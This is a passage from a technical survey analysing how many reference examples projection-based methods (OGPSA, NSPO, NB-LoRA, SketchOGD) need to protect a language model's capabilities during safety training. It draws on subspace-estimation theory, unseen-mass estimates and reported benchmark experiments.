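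Yu and colleagues show with an example that the factor of 2 cannot be improved. In their example, the true matrix has eigenvalue 3 in d directions and 1 in the others, where d is at most half the dimension. The sample matrix has the same eigenvectors, but its eigenvalue is 2 in d of the directions where the true eigenvalue is 1, and slightly less than 2 everywhere else. The error is barely more than 1, yet the estimated leading subspace is orthogonal to the true one.

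Together, the two results imply that the developer needs n ≈ 4r · (‖C‖/(s · gap))² examples, up to a constant factor, to keep sin Θ below s. Halving the gap quadruples the number of examples. With an effective rank of 12 and a largest eigenvalue of 100, the gap of 98 requires about 1,250 examples at s = 0.2, and a gap of 1 would require about 12 million.

NSPO's threshold and NB-LoRA's 99% rule both cut the spectrum among small eigenvalues. If the spectrum declines smoothly, neighbouring eigenvalues there differ very little. The Davis–Kahan bound then gives hardly any assurance that another sample from the same source would produce the same protected subspace.

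### Why the average residual behaves better

A developer may not need the exact subspace. If two directions carry almost the same amount of activation, protecting the wrong one costs little on average. Reconstruction error captures this idea. With P̂ for projection onto the estimated subspace, it is

R = E‖x − P̂x‖²,

the mean squared residual of a fresh draw from the distribution that supplied the sample.

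Rudi, Canas and Rosasco (2014), in *On the Sample Complexity of Subspace Learning*, bounded this error without assuming any gap between eigenvalues. They considered spectra in which the j-th eigenvalue shrinks like j⁻ᵃ for some a greater than 1. If the developer keeps enough directions, the reconstruction error is, with high probability, at most of order

(log n / n)^(1 − 1/a).

Each example helps more when the eigenvalues decay faster. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes about 2.5 times as many examples for a = 4, four times as many for a = 2, and 32 times as many for a = 1.25. When the eigenvalues decay slowly, a few hundred reference examples can therefore be too few even for the domains they cover.

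The bound also stops improving once the number of directions kept reaches order (n/log n)^(1/a). Rudi and colleagues tested this on points drawn uniformly from an interval and mapped into an infinite-dimensional space, where the eigenvalues decay with a = 2. In 1,000 trials with 1,000 points each, the error fell steeply as they kept more directions, then flattened near the predicted number without reaching zero. For a = 2, quadrupling the sample only about doubles the number of directions worth keeping.

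Extra directions do no statistical harm in their setting, because each larger estimate contains the smaller ones, but in safety training every extra protected direction restricts what the model can learn. The levelling-off point is therefore a natural place to stop adding directions, and it depends on the sample size, unlike NB-LoRA's fixed 99% threshold.

Reiss and Wahl compared the estimated subspace with the best one of the same dimension. For three common shapes of spectrum (exponential decay, polynomial decay, and a few large eigenvalues above a flat floor), they proved that a sample proportional to the number of directions kept is enough to bring reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. This is encouraging for activation-based methods because it implies that for layer 30 of the model in NB-LoRA's experiments, which had 1,655 protected directions, some multiple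 of 1,655 independent activation vectors would give nearly the best average protection available from that many directions.

However, an estimated subspace can reconstruct the data well and still be badly wrong. Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues 100, 2 and 1.9, and the developer keeps two directions. Keeping the first two gives the lowest reconstruction error, 1.9. If sampling noise makes the third direction look slightly stronger than the second, the developer protects the first and third instead, and the error rises only to 2.0. But the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces is then 90 degrees, and an input along the second direction has no protection.

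The general formulas show where the discrepancy comes from. The distance between subspaces counts every confusion of a kept direction j with a discarded direction k equally, whereas the excess reconstruction error weights each confusion by the difference between eigenvalues. For Gaussian data and large n, Reiss and Wahl's results imply that each such pair adds on average

- λ_jλ_k / (n(λ_j − λ_k)²) to the sum of squared sines of the principal angles, and
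- λ_jλ_k / (n(λ_j − λ_k)) to the excess reconstruction error.

With eigenvalues of 2 and 1.9 and 10,000 draws, these come to 0.038 and 0.0038. The estimated subspace is typically off by about 11 degrees, but the average residual rises by only 0.2%. If all eigenvalues are equal, there is no true leading subspace, and every subspace of a given dimension reconstructs equally well.

The reconstruction results require a moderate number of samples and are enough for a developer who cares about average performance on the reference distribution. Protecting one particular ability requires the subspace to contain that ability's directions, which only the more demanding angle bounds address.

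### Sketching gradients to save memory

Gradient methods that protect many directions can need a lot of storage, because each stored gradient is as large as the model. At two bytes per number, a thousand gradients of a seven-billion-parameter model take up 14 terabytes. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) stores gradients individually, so its memory use grows with every example.

*SketchOGD* (Min, Wright and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps a compressed summary of fixed size.

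1. Start with a matrix Y of zeros, with p rows and k columns.
2. After training on a task, take a number of its examples. For each one, compute the gradient g of the score that the network gives to the correct class. Draw a vector ω of k random normal numbers, add gωᵀ to Y, and discard g.
3. Before the next task, compute a set B of perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of Y.
4. During the next task, let the ordinary optimizer propose a change to the weights, remove its components along B, and apply the rest.

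If the columns of a matrix G are all the gradients so far, and Ω is the matrix of random numbers, then each column of Y = GΩ is a random weighted sum of all the gradients. Directions that many gradients share, or that a few large gradients point in, therefore dominate Y, which contains only directions in the span of the gradients.

Two details of SketchOGD are relevant to safety training methods. It projects the optimizer's finished update, which avoids the problem that Adam causes when a method projects only the gradient. It also uses the gradient of the correct class's score, whereas OGPSA uses the gradient of the loss. Doan and colleagues point out that a method built on loss gradients gives the least weight to tasks the network has learned well, because their errors are small, and that the network can then unlearn those tasks.

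A second version, SketchOGD-2, keeps Ω fixed and adds g(gᵀΩ) to Y for each gradient g. This sketches GGᵀ, which has the same span as G but gives long gradients more weight. It has to store Ω as well as Y, so at equal memory it can protect only half as many directions. A third version adds another sketch that uses the symmetry of GGᵀ.

Min and colleagues measure the quality of a sketch by

error = Σ ‖g − proj_B g‖²,

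where the sum runs over all the gradients that entered the sketch. This is the sum of their squared residuals. They prefer it to a distance between subspaces because OGD most needs to represent the directions that occur often.

Their bounds split the eigenvalues of GGᵀ into the γ largest, the head, and the others, the tail. Theorem IV.1 covers the basic version, and Theorem IV.3 covers SketchOGD-2. The expected errors are at most

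- Theorem IV.1: (1 + γ/(k − γ − 1)) · (sum of the tail)
- Theorem IV.3: (sum of the tail) + γ/(k − γ − 1) · (sum of the squared tail) · (sum of 1/λ over the head).

Both bounds hold for every γ up to k − 2, so the best choice of γ gives the tightest bound. Min and colleagues illustrate the difference with the spectrum used above, ten eigenvalues of 100 and a hundred of 2. With a sketch size of k = 21 and a split after the tenth eigenvalue, the tail sums to 200 and γ/(k − γ − 1) is 10/10 = 1. The first bound is 2 · 200 = 400. For the second, the squares of the tail eigenvalues sum to 400 and the reciprocals of the head eigenvalues sum to 0.1, so the bound is 200 + 1 · 400 · 0.1 = 240. The total squared length of the gradients is 1,200, so at most a third of it remains exposed under the first bound and at most a fifth under the second.

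| Sketch size k | Bound of Theorem IV.1 | Bound of Theorem IV.3 | Error of the best k directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,200 | 600 | 196 |
| 21 | 400 | 240 | 178 |
| 31 | 300 | 220 | 158 |

A sketch therefore needs noticeably more columns than there are dominant directions. The first bound gives no guarantee with 12 columns for 10 dominant directions, or with any sketch size if all eigenvalues are equal.

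These bounds do not depend on the number of examples. The gradients are fixed, and the expectation is only over the random numbers in the sketch. A sketch of 21 columns may represent a million gradients well, but that does not mean 21 gradients, or 200, would have been enough to find the same directions.

### What happened when sketches saw more gradients

Min and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers that learned several tasks in sequence. They compressed 100,000 gradients to 1,200 vectors on two benchmarks of ten tasks each. Rotated MNIST turns handwritten digits by a different angle in each task, and Permuted MNIST scrambles their pixels differently in each. In a second experiment, they compressed only 4,800 gradients, so they could compare the method with OGD that stored all of them.

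| Method | Gradients seen | Directions protected (about) | Rotated MNIST | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 0 | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| OGD with randomly chosen gradients | 1,200 | 1,200 | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| SketchOGD, basic version | 4,800 | 1,200 | 86.3% | 83.0% |
| SketchOGD, basic version | 100,000 | 1,200 | 86.5% | 83.2% |
| SketchOGD-2 | 4,800 | 600 | 86.0% | 81.8% |
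| SketchOGD-2 | 100,000 | 600 | 87.6% | 82.6% |
| OGD with all gradients stored | 4,800 | 4,800 | 88.8% | 83.8% |

Using twenty times as many gradients made almost no difference to the basic version and improved SketchOGD-2 by about one point. Storing 4,800 uncompressed gradients worked better than either sketch of 100,000. On these benchmarks, the number of protected directions limited performance more than the number of examples used to compute them.

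Min and colleagues also plotted the singular values of 4,800 gradients. These fell so fast that about 300 directions held most of the information on each of three digit benchmarks, though the decline was slower for Permuted MNIST. But sketches with 1,200 directions still scored 2.5 points below full OGD on Rotated MNIST. Exact principal directions did no better than the sketch, so its randomness does not explain the shortfall. The small part of the gradients that compression discards can evidently affect accuracy. These networks had only about 114,000 parameters, and the gradient spectra of language models may be different.

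The same experiments suggest caution about methods that rely on a single averaged gradient, which can work very well on one set of tasks and fail on another. A-GEM, a faster variant of Gradient Episodic Memory, checks each update against one gradient averaged over stored examples. It scored highest on Rotated MNIST, with 90.2%. But on Split CIFAR, a sequence of 20 photograph tasks run on a network of 1.6 million parameters, it reached only 37.9%, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training and 67.6% for basic SketchOGD. Doan and colleagues also found that A-GEM did worse than ordinary training, with 47.6% against 56.1%. Min and colleagues suggest that a single gradient is ineffective for larger models. Neither experiment isolates the cause, and unlike OGPSA, A-GEM projects only when gradients conflict.

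### Principal directions and sketched Jacobians

Doan and colleagues' PCA-OGD compresses gradients after each task by sampling some, computing their principal directions, and storing the d strongest. In their idealised linear regime, the bound on forgetting a task under ordinary training is proportional to the square of the largest singular value of that task's gradient matrix. Under PCA-OGD, it is proportional to the square of the (d + 1)-th singular value, the largest left unprotected. In the example spectrum, whose eigenvalues are squared singular values, protecting ten directions reduces this factor from 100 to 2.

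Unlike SketchOGD's error, which is a sum over gradients, this factor concerns the worst remaining direction. But the bound assumes the stored directions are the task's leading ones, so it omits the sampling error that Davis–Kahan describes.

On Rotated MNIST, 200 directions explained 90.71% of the variance of the gradients, and PCA-OGD with 100 directions per task matched OGD with 200 stored gradients. Its average accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 77.4% for OGD. On Permuted MNIST, where the tasks share little structure, the two were almost equal, at 81.4% and 81.0%. Doan and colleagues constructed a case with a flat spectrum in which OGD beats PCA-OGD. Both methods project against gradients computed at earlier parameters, and these gradients become outdated as the network changes.

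Heckel (2021), in *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*, replaced projection with a penalty. The Jacobian J of a task has one row per training example, the gradient of the model's output on that example. Multiplying J by a random matrix with s rows gives a sketch K with s rows. When the model learns the next task, the training loss includes the extra term

(λ/2) ‖K(θ − θ_A)‖²,

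where θ_A denotes the parameters after the first task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is large for changes that would alter the old outputs and small for others. If the model is linear in its parameters, λ is 1 and the penalty uses J itself, the result is identical to training on both tasks together.

Heckel proved that the sketch gives nearly the same result if s is large enough relative to the effective rank of J. (Heckel defines this through the ratio of J's overall size to its r-th singular value, so the number differs from tr(C)/‖C‖.) For two linear regression tasks with d input features and n examples each, the error relative to the best shared solution is at most of order

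√(d/n) + √(d/s),

multiplied by a factor for the size of the problem. The first term comes from the limited number of examples and the second from compression. A larger sketch reduces only the second. With 100 features and 400 examples, the first term is 0.5 however much memory the developer has.

In Heckel's experiments, a model with 4,704 random features learned to recognise handwritten digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. A sketch with 100 rows performed nearly as well as training on all the data. For scrambled-digit tasks, which had 60,000 training examples each, a sketch with 400 rows also came close, but the gap grew with every task. Heckel attributes this to errors that accumulate from one approximation to the next.

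Heckel also analysed elastic weight consolidation, which keeps only the diagonal of JᵀJ and so ignores interactions between parameters. On some problems, its error rate is at least 1.5 times the optimum for every penalty strength, even with infinitely many examples, because more data cannot make the diagonal represent those interactions. Larger batches likewise cannot help OGPSA protect capabilities that its two averaged gradients are unable to represent.

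### Gradients that never entered the sample

Every bound in this section applies either to new draws from the distribution that supplied the sample (the covariance and reconstruction results) or to the gradients that the developer fed in (the sketching results). Most are also bounds on averages or sums, in which a skill that occurs rarely has little weight.

However many examples are drawn from the same source, they will not protect a direction that the reference inputs never use, even if the reconstruction error falls to zero. An unseen capability that relies on such a direction is therefore left exposed. The bounds would be the same if the capability relied on directions that the reference inputs use heavily. Which case applies depends on how the model shares directions between its abilities, and none of these theorems covers that.

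## What theory says about rare and absent skills

Probability theory gives fairly exact estimates of how many of a model's skills a random sample misses. The missed skills may still be protected if they share directions with sampled ones, but the theory behind this assumes a simple internal structure that a language model may not have.

### The odds of drawing a rare skill

If a fraction p of the examples in a source exercise a skill, then n independent random draws all miss that skill with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p.

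| Frequency of the skill | Chance that 200 examples include it | Chance that 1,000 examples include it | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 30,000 |

Skills that are rare individually can be common together. A thousand skills that each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000 together account for a tenth of all use, but 200 examples would include only about 20 of them. A 95% chance of including all thousand requires about 99,000 examples.

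If the source never exercises a skill, such as Basque in a collection of English instructions, p is zero and no sample will include that skill, however large the sample is.

### Estimating what the sample missed

A developer who doesn't know the skill frequencies can still estimate how much a sample has missed. This missed share, called the unseen mass, is the total frequency of skills absent from the sample, which is also the chance that the next example needs one of them. Its expected value after n draws is Σ p_j(1 − p_j)ⁿ, where p_j is the frequency of skill j.

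I. J. Good and Alan Turing noticed that this sum also gives the expected number of singletons, the skills that occur exactly once. Any of n + 1 draws could be a skill's only occurrence, so the expected number of singletons is (n + 1) Σ p_j(1 − p_j)ⁿ. They therefore estimated the unseen mass after n draws as the number of singletons divided by n. *Forking* (2026), which applies the idea to language-model training, notes that this ratio strictly estimates the unseen mass after n − 1 draws. The difference is negligible for a few hundred examples.

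Suppose a developer labels 200 reference examples by skill and finds 97 skills, 78 of which occur only once. The estimated unseen mass is 78/200, or 39%. The number of skills that occur once has a standard deviation of at most about 9, so the estimate has a standard deviation of at most about 4 percentage points.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) derives a formula for the number of new items that a second sample of equal size would add. The formula is valid when frequencies roughly follow a power law. Applied to the same counts, it gives about 72 new skills, which would reduce the unseen mass only from 39% to about 34%.

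The estimate works well for power laws, which have many rare items, but it can fail when frequencies fall off faster. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of the estimate to calculate how much of a language model's knowledge remains unexpressed after repeated sampling. Its experiments used a sample size of 100,000, far more than a typical reference set contains.

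### A model of skills with power-law frequencies

The unseen mass shrinks at a rate that depends on the frequencies of the rarest skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge consists of discrete units called quanta, such as facts, algorithms or other basic skills. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and training adds the most useful quanta first. The k-th most common quantum helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^(−s), for some exponent s above 1.

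Their model explains why larger networks have steadily lower loss. A network that has learned the first N quanta still incurs extra loss from the others, whose total frequency is proportional to N^(−(s−1)). If the number of quanta a network can learn grows in proportion to its number of parameters, the loss falls as a power of model size with exponent s − 1. In Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, which implies s = 1.083.

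They also estimated s from gradients. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, computed the gradient of the loss on each, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. They then ranked the groups by size. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, size fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

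For a power law with exponent s, a theorem that Ben-Hamou and colleagues take from Karlin implies that the unseen mass shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/s)). With the constants included, the unseen mass is approximately as follows.

| Exponent s | 200 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws | Increase in sample needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 4 times |
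| 1.24 | 39% | 29% | 18% | 12% | 36 times |
| 1.083 | 74% | 66% | 55% | 46% | 8,500 times |

At either of the exponents measured on Pythia, going from 200 examples to 1,000 helps only a little. But the measurement is too rough to determine how much 200 examples miss, because the unseen mass after 200 draws is 88% at an exponent of 1.04 and 19% at 1.44.

These figures probably overstate the problem. A model can lose only skills that it has. If it had learned the million most common quanta, then at s = 1.083 the sample would miss the skills behind 63% of the uses of learned quanta, compared with 74% for all quanta. The frequencies are also per token, and 200 answers of 200 tokens each contain 40,000 tokens. If those were independent draws, the sample would miss the skills behind 14% of the uses of all quanta at s = 1.24 and 49% at s = 1.083. They are not independent, so the true figures should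 lie between these and the figures for 200 draws.

The quantization model may be wrong. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything a network learns is discrete "probably our riskiest", and they found that loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions use several quanta at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model treats skills as independent and ignores how some are built from others. If so, a developer may not need to include a separate example of a rare skill made of common parts.

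Reusing the same examples does not reduce the unseen mass. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes this point about training, where repeated passes over a corpus add no new rare skills. The same applies to OGPSA, which draws a new batch at each refresh but always from the same reference set.

### Sampled skills that stay unprotected

Even a skill that the sample includes can stay unprotected, and NB-LoRA's 99% rule can drop several at once. Suppose common skills account for 99% of the spectral energy of the reference activations, and ten rare skills account for 0.1% each, in ten directions orthogonal to one another and to all the rest. The rule then leaves out all ten directions. The average reconstruction error is only 1%, but the inputs of all ten rare skills lie entirely outside the protected subspace.

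More examples from the same source would not help, because the ten skills would still each hold 0.1% of the energy. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would protect nine of them, and sampling noise would determine which one was left out. NSPO's very low cut-off would probably protect all ten, but safety training would then lose ten more directions in that layer.

OGPSA can fail to protect a sampled skill even more easily, because it averages the gradients within a domain. Suppose 999 examples in a domain have the gradient a and one has the gradient b, where a and b are orthogonal unit vectors. The mean is 0.999a + 0.001b. Removing the mean's direction from b shortens it by less than one part in a million, so almost all of b remains unprotected.

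### Leverage and isolated directions

Numerical analysts face the same problem when they replace a huge matrix with a sample of its rows. Let A be a matrix whose rows a_i are the gradients or activations from a large pool of examples. The leverage score of row i is

τ_i = a_iᵀ(AᵀA)⁺a_i,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, an inverse that ignores directions no row uses. Cohen, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation*, give a more intuitive characterisation. To write a_i as a weighted sum of the rows of A, one can choose many sets of weights, and the leverage score is the smallest possible sum of their squares. If a row has many copies, the weight can spread across them and the score is low. If it has a component that is orthogonal to every other row, it must use itself with weight 1, so its score is 1, the maximum.

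The scores add up to the rank of A, and the highest one is the matrix's coherence. For example, if 999 rows are (1, 0) and one row is (0, 1), the common rows score 1/999 each and the isolated row scores 1. A uniform sample of 200 rows has a 20% chance of including the isolated row, and without it the sample loses the second dimension. If each vector had 500 copies, every score would be 1/500 and the sample would almost certainly include both. Uniform sampling therefore works when coherence is low, but Cohen and colleagues warn that it could be "disastrous" otherwise.

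Sampling in proportion to leverage solves the problem, since it picks the isolated row as often as the other 999 combined. Exact leverage scores take a lot of computation, so Cohen and colleagues start with a uniform sample, use it to estimate the scores of all the rows, and sample again using those estimates. A developer could adapt this to reference sets by building a protected subspace from a first sample, measuring the residuals of a much larger pool, and adding the examples with the largest residuals. This would find isolated directions if the pool contains them.

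Leverage also gives a version of the Good–Turing argument for directions. Among any m + 1 rows in a d-dimensional space, a row outside the span of the others has leverage 1. The leverage scores sum to at most d, so there are at most d such rows. If the rows are random draws, each is equally likely to be the last, so the chance that a new draw falls outside the span of the m earlier ones is at most d/(m + 1).

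For a layer with 2,048-dimensional inputs and 40,000 independent tokens, the chance that a new token's input falls outside the span of the sampled inputs is at most about 5%. For 200 gradients in a space of billions of dimensions, the bound is useless unless the gradients of all the model's skills together occupy far fewer dimensions. If they occupied only 20, at most 10% of new gradients would fall outside the span. Both percentages are shares of all draws, so a rare skill could still lie entirely outside the span.

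### Average error and the worst-served group

Balancing the sample does not always correct the neglect of rare skills. NB-LoRA's eigenvectors minimise average reconstruction error, as do the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA). In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) ran PCA on photographs of faces and found a higher error for women than for men, even when they sampled men and women with equal probability.

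Suppose half the reference examples are mathematics and half are poetry. Mathematics has average energies of 10 and 8 in two directions, and poetry has an average energy of 3 in a third. If the developer keeps two directions, PCA picks the two for mathematics, and poetry gets no protection even though it makes up half the sample.

For each group, Samadi and colleagues instead calculate how much worse the shared subspace is than the best subspace of the same size for that group alone, and they minimise the larger of these two losses. In the example, PCA gives poetry a loss of 3 and mathematics none. Tilting the second direction partly towards poetry gives both a loss of about 2.2. Samadi and colleagues prove that the optimal solution always equalises the two losses, and that allowing one extra dimension is enough to compute such a solution in polynomial time.

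*Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) adds directions one by one and keeps the groups' losses equal at each step, so a developer could stop after any number of directions. Applied to reference sets, this would protect a weakly represented domain better than a larger sample would. But the developer has to label the groups in advance, and the method does not help a skill that no group contains.

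### When an absent skill is safe anyway

An absent skill has no residual if its gradient lies in the protected subspace. This would happen often if a language model's many skills relied on a small number of shared directions.

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) studies a similar situation in multi-task learning. All tasks share a representation, a function that turns a d-dimensional input into r features, with r usually much smaller than d. Each task then applies its own simple function to those features. In the linear case, task j has a vector α_j of r weights. The features are learned only from the tasks' outputs, so if no training task uses a feature, training cannot distinguish the correct version of that feature from a wrong one. A new task that depends on it then gets no benefit from the earlier training.

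Their task-diversity condition rules this out. Let A be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors of the t training tasks. The tasks are diverse if ν, the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/t, is greater than zero. It measures how strongly the tasks use the direction they use least. With n examples from each training task and m from the new one, the excess error on the new task in logistic regression is then, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

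(1/ν)(√(dr²/(nt)) + √(r/n)) + √(r/m).

*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) obtains an error of order dr/(nt) + r/m for linear representations, where d is the input dimension, r is the dimension of the shared representation, t is the number of training tasks, n is the number of examples per training task, and m is the number of examples from the new task. Only the last term depends on m, and it contains r where learning from scratch would give d. With d = 2,000, r = 20 and 50 training tasks of 10,000 examples each, 200 examples of a new task give 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. Ordinary regression on those 200 examples alone would give d/m = 10.

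These theorems do not apply directly to gradient projection, because an unseen capability supplies no examples and the aim is to preserve it, not to learn it. Their geometric condition does carry over. Suppose every skill's gradient is a combination of the same three perpendicular directions, and the reference domains have gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). An unseen skill with gradient (2, −3, 0) is fully protected, and one with gradient (0, 0, 1) is fully exposed. ν is zero in this example.

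Adding a fourth domain with gradient (0, 0, 1) raises ν to 0.25. If its gradient is (0, 0, 0.1), ν is only 0.0025. With exact gradients, either domain protects the unseen skill completely. With noisy estimates, the weaker gradient is much less useful, because reproducing (0, 0, 1) from it requires a weight of 10, which multiplies the estimation error by 10. The sum of the squared weights, here 100, is the leverage score of the unseen skill relative to the sampled ones. It is at most the squared length of the skill's gradient divided by tν, so diverse domains limit how much the estimation error is amplified.

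With its default of two domains, OGPSA could satisfy the condition only if all skills shared at most two directions, which seems very unlikely. Adding domains would take little compute, since Sun and colleagues need just one extra gradient computation per domain at each refresh. NSPO and NB-LoRA are more likely to satisfy the condition because they protect hundreds or thousands of input directions in each layer.

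The main assumption is that tasks share a low-dimensional representation, and the theorems provide no evidence that language models have one. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) assumes that the new task's weights lie in the span of the training tasks' weights, and states that there is no guarantee for a task with "totally unexplored functionalities". Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution, which is false of programming and poetry. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) weights each direction by how much the shared features vary along it, so a direction that the training inputs seldom use receives little weight.

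Some kinds of knowledge probably share less structure than others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyses arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where knowing one answer provides no information about another. It proves that a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the fraction of training examples whose question occurs only once. Shared structure cannot help a model learn these facts, but it might help protect them if the model recalls all birthdays through the same mechanism. Whatever is specific to each birthday could still remain unprotected. Arithmetic is more promising because the same procedure handles many sums.

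### What a developer would have to measure

To apply the counting argument, a developer needs to know how often each skill is used in practice, or at least how many skills appear exactly once in a labelled sample. Both require a definition of a skill. Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by gradient, which provides a definition that matches the geometry of projection, although their method assumes that each token uses a single skill.

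The argument from shared directions requires measuring the residuals of skills that the developer deliberately left out of the reference data. A naive measurement would exaggerate them, because sampling noise in a gradient lies almost entirely outside the protected subspace. At a noise scale of 100, averaging 200 examples leaves noise with half the squared length of the true gradient, so even a perfectly protected skill would appear to have a third of its gradient's squared length outside the subspace. To avoid this, the developer can compute the skill's gradient on two separate batches, remove the protected part from each, and take the inner product of the remainders. The noise in the two batches is independent, so its contribution to the inner product is zero on average.

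Repeating this while adding domains to the reference set would show which argument describes the model better. If the residuals of omitted skills shrink towards zero after a few dozen domains, the skills share directions and a small, diverse set can be enough. If each new domain protects little beyond itself, the sampling odds apply almost unchanged. The developer would also have to compare the residuals with the safety gradients throughout training, because residuals alone indicate only the worst case.

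## Experiments that vary the number of reference examples

The most direct way to find out how many reference examples a method needs is to train the same model several times with reference sets of different sizes. The OGPSA, NSPO and NB-LoRA papers all report experiments of this kind. They compare benchmark scores instead of measuring residuals, so their results show whether an ability survived but not how much of its gradient lay outside the protected subspace.

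### OGPSA with 50 to 200 examples per domain

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 50, 100, 150 or 200 examples in each of their two reference domains. Their benchmarks include SimpleQA (answering short factual questions), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and StrongReject (resisting harmful requests, where a higher score is safer).

| Examples per domain | SimpleQA, DPO | IFEval, DPO | StrongReject, DPO | SimpleQA, supervised | IFEval, supervised | StrongReject, supervised |
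|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.33 | 64.33 | 44.83 | 3.33 | 64.33 | 44.83 |
| No projection | 1.57 | 63.22 | 63.60 | 0.79 | 57.30 | 90.48 |
| 50 | 3.37 | 61.18 | 70.69 | 3.35 | 61.74 | 86.87 |
| 100 | 3.37 | 64.33 | 71.29 | 3.54 | 63.22 | 85.61 |
| 150 | 3.24 | 61.92 | 72.48 | 3.47 | 63.03 | 87.37 |
| 200 | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.64 | 3.61 | 63.03 | 87.43 |

SimpleQA gives the clearest result. The original model answered 144 of its 4,326 questions correctly. DPO without projection reduced that to 68, while the four runs with projection scored 146, 146, 140 and 145. Chance alone gives a count of this size a standard deviation of about 12, so the loss without projection is real. The differences between sample sizes are within noise, so 50 examples protected factual recall as well as 200 did.

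The IFEval scores after DPO rise by three points between 50 and 100 reference examples, fall by more than two between 100 and 150, and then rise again. Noise explains this pattern better than a real effect of sample size. The best and worst runs differ by 17 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and the difference between two independent counts of this size would have a standard deviation of about 16. That estimate somewhat overstates the noise in the answers, because every run uses the same prompts, but it leaves out variation between training runs. Sun and colleagues report no error bars. Unprotected DPO lowered the IFEval score by only 1.1 points, and two of the four protected runs scored below the unprotected one, so these scores provide little evidence about protection at any sample size.

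Supervised training did more damage to instruction-following, so its IFEval scores are more informative. All four protected runs recovered most of the seven-point loss, though the run with 50 examples did slightly worse than the others. MMLU also rose with the number of examples, from 71.71 with 50 to 72.43 with 100 and 73.21 with both 150 and 200. The scores are all multiples of 1/1,400, so the test apparently used 1,400 questions, and the whole rise would be 21 more correct answers.

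The agreement between the supervised rows for 150 and 200 examples is weak evidence that the curve has levelled off, because someone may have mixed up the two runs. The rows have identical MMLU and IFEval scores, and the main results for the default setting of 200 examples combine the SimpleQA score from one row with the StrongReject score from the other.

OGPSA's design gives another reason to expect a flat curve, because each refresh averages gradients over only a small batch, however large the reference set. The token counts that Sun and colleagues report for supervised training give a rough estimate of the batch size. Mixing in 10,000 UltraFeedback examples for three passes added 21.24 million tokens, or about 708 per example per pass. OGPSA added 0.42 million tokens over about eight refreshes, or about 52,500 per refresh. If the reference examples were of similar length, each refresh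 used at most 74 UltraFeedback examples, and fewer once HaluEval's share is subtracted. Going from 100 to 200 reference examples therefore probably left the noise in each averaged gradient unchanged and only enlarged the pool from which batches were drawn. Varying the batch size would test the estimation theory more directly.

### NSPO with 512 to 2,048 examples

Niu and colleagues varied the size of the sample that NSPO uses to find each layer's protected directions, also on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They report "a consistent improvement in utility and a decreasing trend of safety" as the sample grows, but the individual scores in their appendix do not show a steady trend in either. The averages below cover six safety benchmarks, scored by the percentage of harmful prompts that led to a harmful answer, and seven benchmarks of general ability.

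| Examples | Average attack success (lower is safer) | Average general score | SORRY-Bench attack success | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.3 | 58.9 | 41.88 | 37.80 |
| 512 | 4.1 | 58.8 | 20.91 | 36.40 |
| 1,024 | 4.9 | 59.3 | 23.86 | 38.50 |
| 1,536 | 4.8 | 59.4 | 23.64 | 38.50 |
| 2,048 | 4.5 | 59.2 | 22.73 | 38.50 |

Nearly all the change comes between 512 and 1,024 examples, where general ability rises and safety falls. After that, safety improves again and general ability hardly changes. Half of the gain in general ability comes from OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and most of the safety loss comes from 13 more harmful answers to SORRY-Bench's 440 requests. On most benchmarks, the four runs score within about a point of each other.

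Other results from the same work suggest that differences of this size mean little. Four reported SORRY-Bench scores (19.54, 21.82, 22.95 and 23.86) appear to come from the same default configuration. They span 4.3 points, which is more than the range across the whole sweep, although Niu and colleagues give a standard deviation of only 0.01 over three runs for the 19.54 score.

Even with 512 examples, the average general score was within 0.1 points of the original model's, so a larger sample could prevent almost no further loss. As with OGPSA, the smallest reference set tested already worked, so the experiment cannot show how few examples are enough.

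### NB-LoRA with 32 to 512 examples

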